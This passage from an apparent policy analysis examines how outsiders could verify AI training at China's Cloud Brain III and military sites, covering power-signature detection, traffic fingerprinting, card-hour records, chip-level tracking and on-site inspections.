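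Cloud Brain III's operator, city and planned speed are public. Its official purpose is to train huge models, so an analyst who proved that it was training one would still not know which model it was, who it was for, what data it used, or whether the laboratory planned to disclose it.

Power measurements at the site could help distinguish training a model from serving users. During training, thousands of chips calculate, exchange corrections and start again together, so their power use rises and falls regularly. For Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, one such step took about 17 seconds. Power use is less regular when chips serve users, because requests arrive at different times.

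*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter outside the chips that looks for this rhythm. The detector tracks the most likely frequency through the noise, even if that frequency drifts. It detected training that an operator had declared as inference (running a finished model), and in long runs it caught most disguised cases within a day. The method is of limited use here because someone has to allow the meter to be installed, and Peng Cheng has no reason to declare that it only runs finished models.

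Records of data traffic could reveal more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The device would store hashes of the traffic, which are short fingerprints that change if the data change. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint, require the operator to send the original data to a protected facility, and check the data there. The aim is to stop the results of an undeclared job from leaving through the cables without the auditor's knowledge.

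Ordinary usage records would be simpler, because operators already need to know how many cards each project used and for how long. The table assumes that Cloud Brain III's first 10 EFLOPS consists of 12,500 Ascend 910Cs running at 30% utilisation.

| Job | Card-hours | Share of the machine over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch with 2.3×10^25 operations | 27 million | all of it |
| Continued pretraining of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 5 trillion tokens | 1.7 million | 6% |
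| Repeating the larger Intern-S2-Mobius training | 21,000 | 0.08% |

An unfalsified record of card-hours would make a training run from scratch obvious. Continued pretraining would look like one sizeable project among many, and a small adaptation for military use would not stand out from routine jobs. To identify either, an inspector would have to examine the data and the finished model as well as the card-hours.

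The chips could also provide some of the evidence. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) discusses tracking AI hardware and changing its design so that governments can monitor its use. A chip might, for example, keep a protected record of how much computation it had done. For Cloud Brain III, Huawei would have to build this in and Beijing would have to agree, and the cards already installed would not be covered. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that external devices might cover those cards, but they don't know whether these would work in every case.

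Inspections are the most direct check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes combining them with cameras, supplier information and checks for undeclared computer rooms. A visit to Peng Cheng would be comparatively easy to arrange if the two governments agreed, because it is a civilian laboratory with outside users.

### Why military sites are the hardest case

The NUDT campus could hold weapons research, encrypted communications and other classified work that an inspector might see while visiting an AI cluster. The university would therefore have good reasons to refuse a visit even if it had no secret model, so outsiders could infer very little from a refusal.

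Arms control treaties have had limited success in opening secret sites to inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of almost any site, though the host country may cover equipment and restrict access to protect unrelated secrets. No member requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. An AI inspection would be harder in one respect, because a chemical weapon leaves physical traces, while the same chips can train a translation model one month and a targeting model the next.

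An agreement that exempted military sites would leave out any cluster that NUDT built for itself. It could still cover the civilian centres in Tianjin and Guangzhou, which house the best-known Tianhe machines. Inspectors there could check how much computing time a military customer had used, but they would need access to the customer's files to learn what it had trained.
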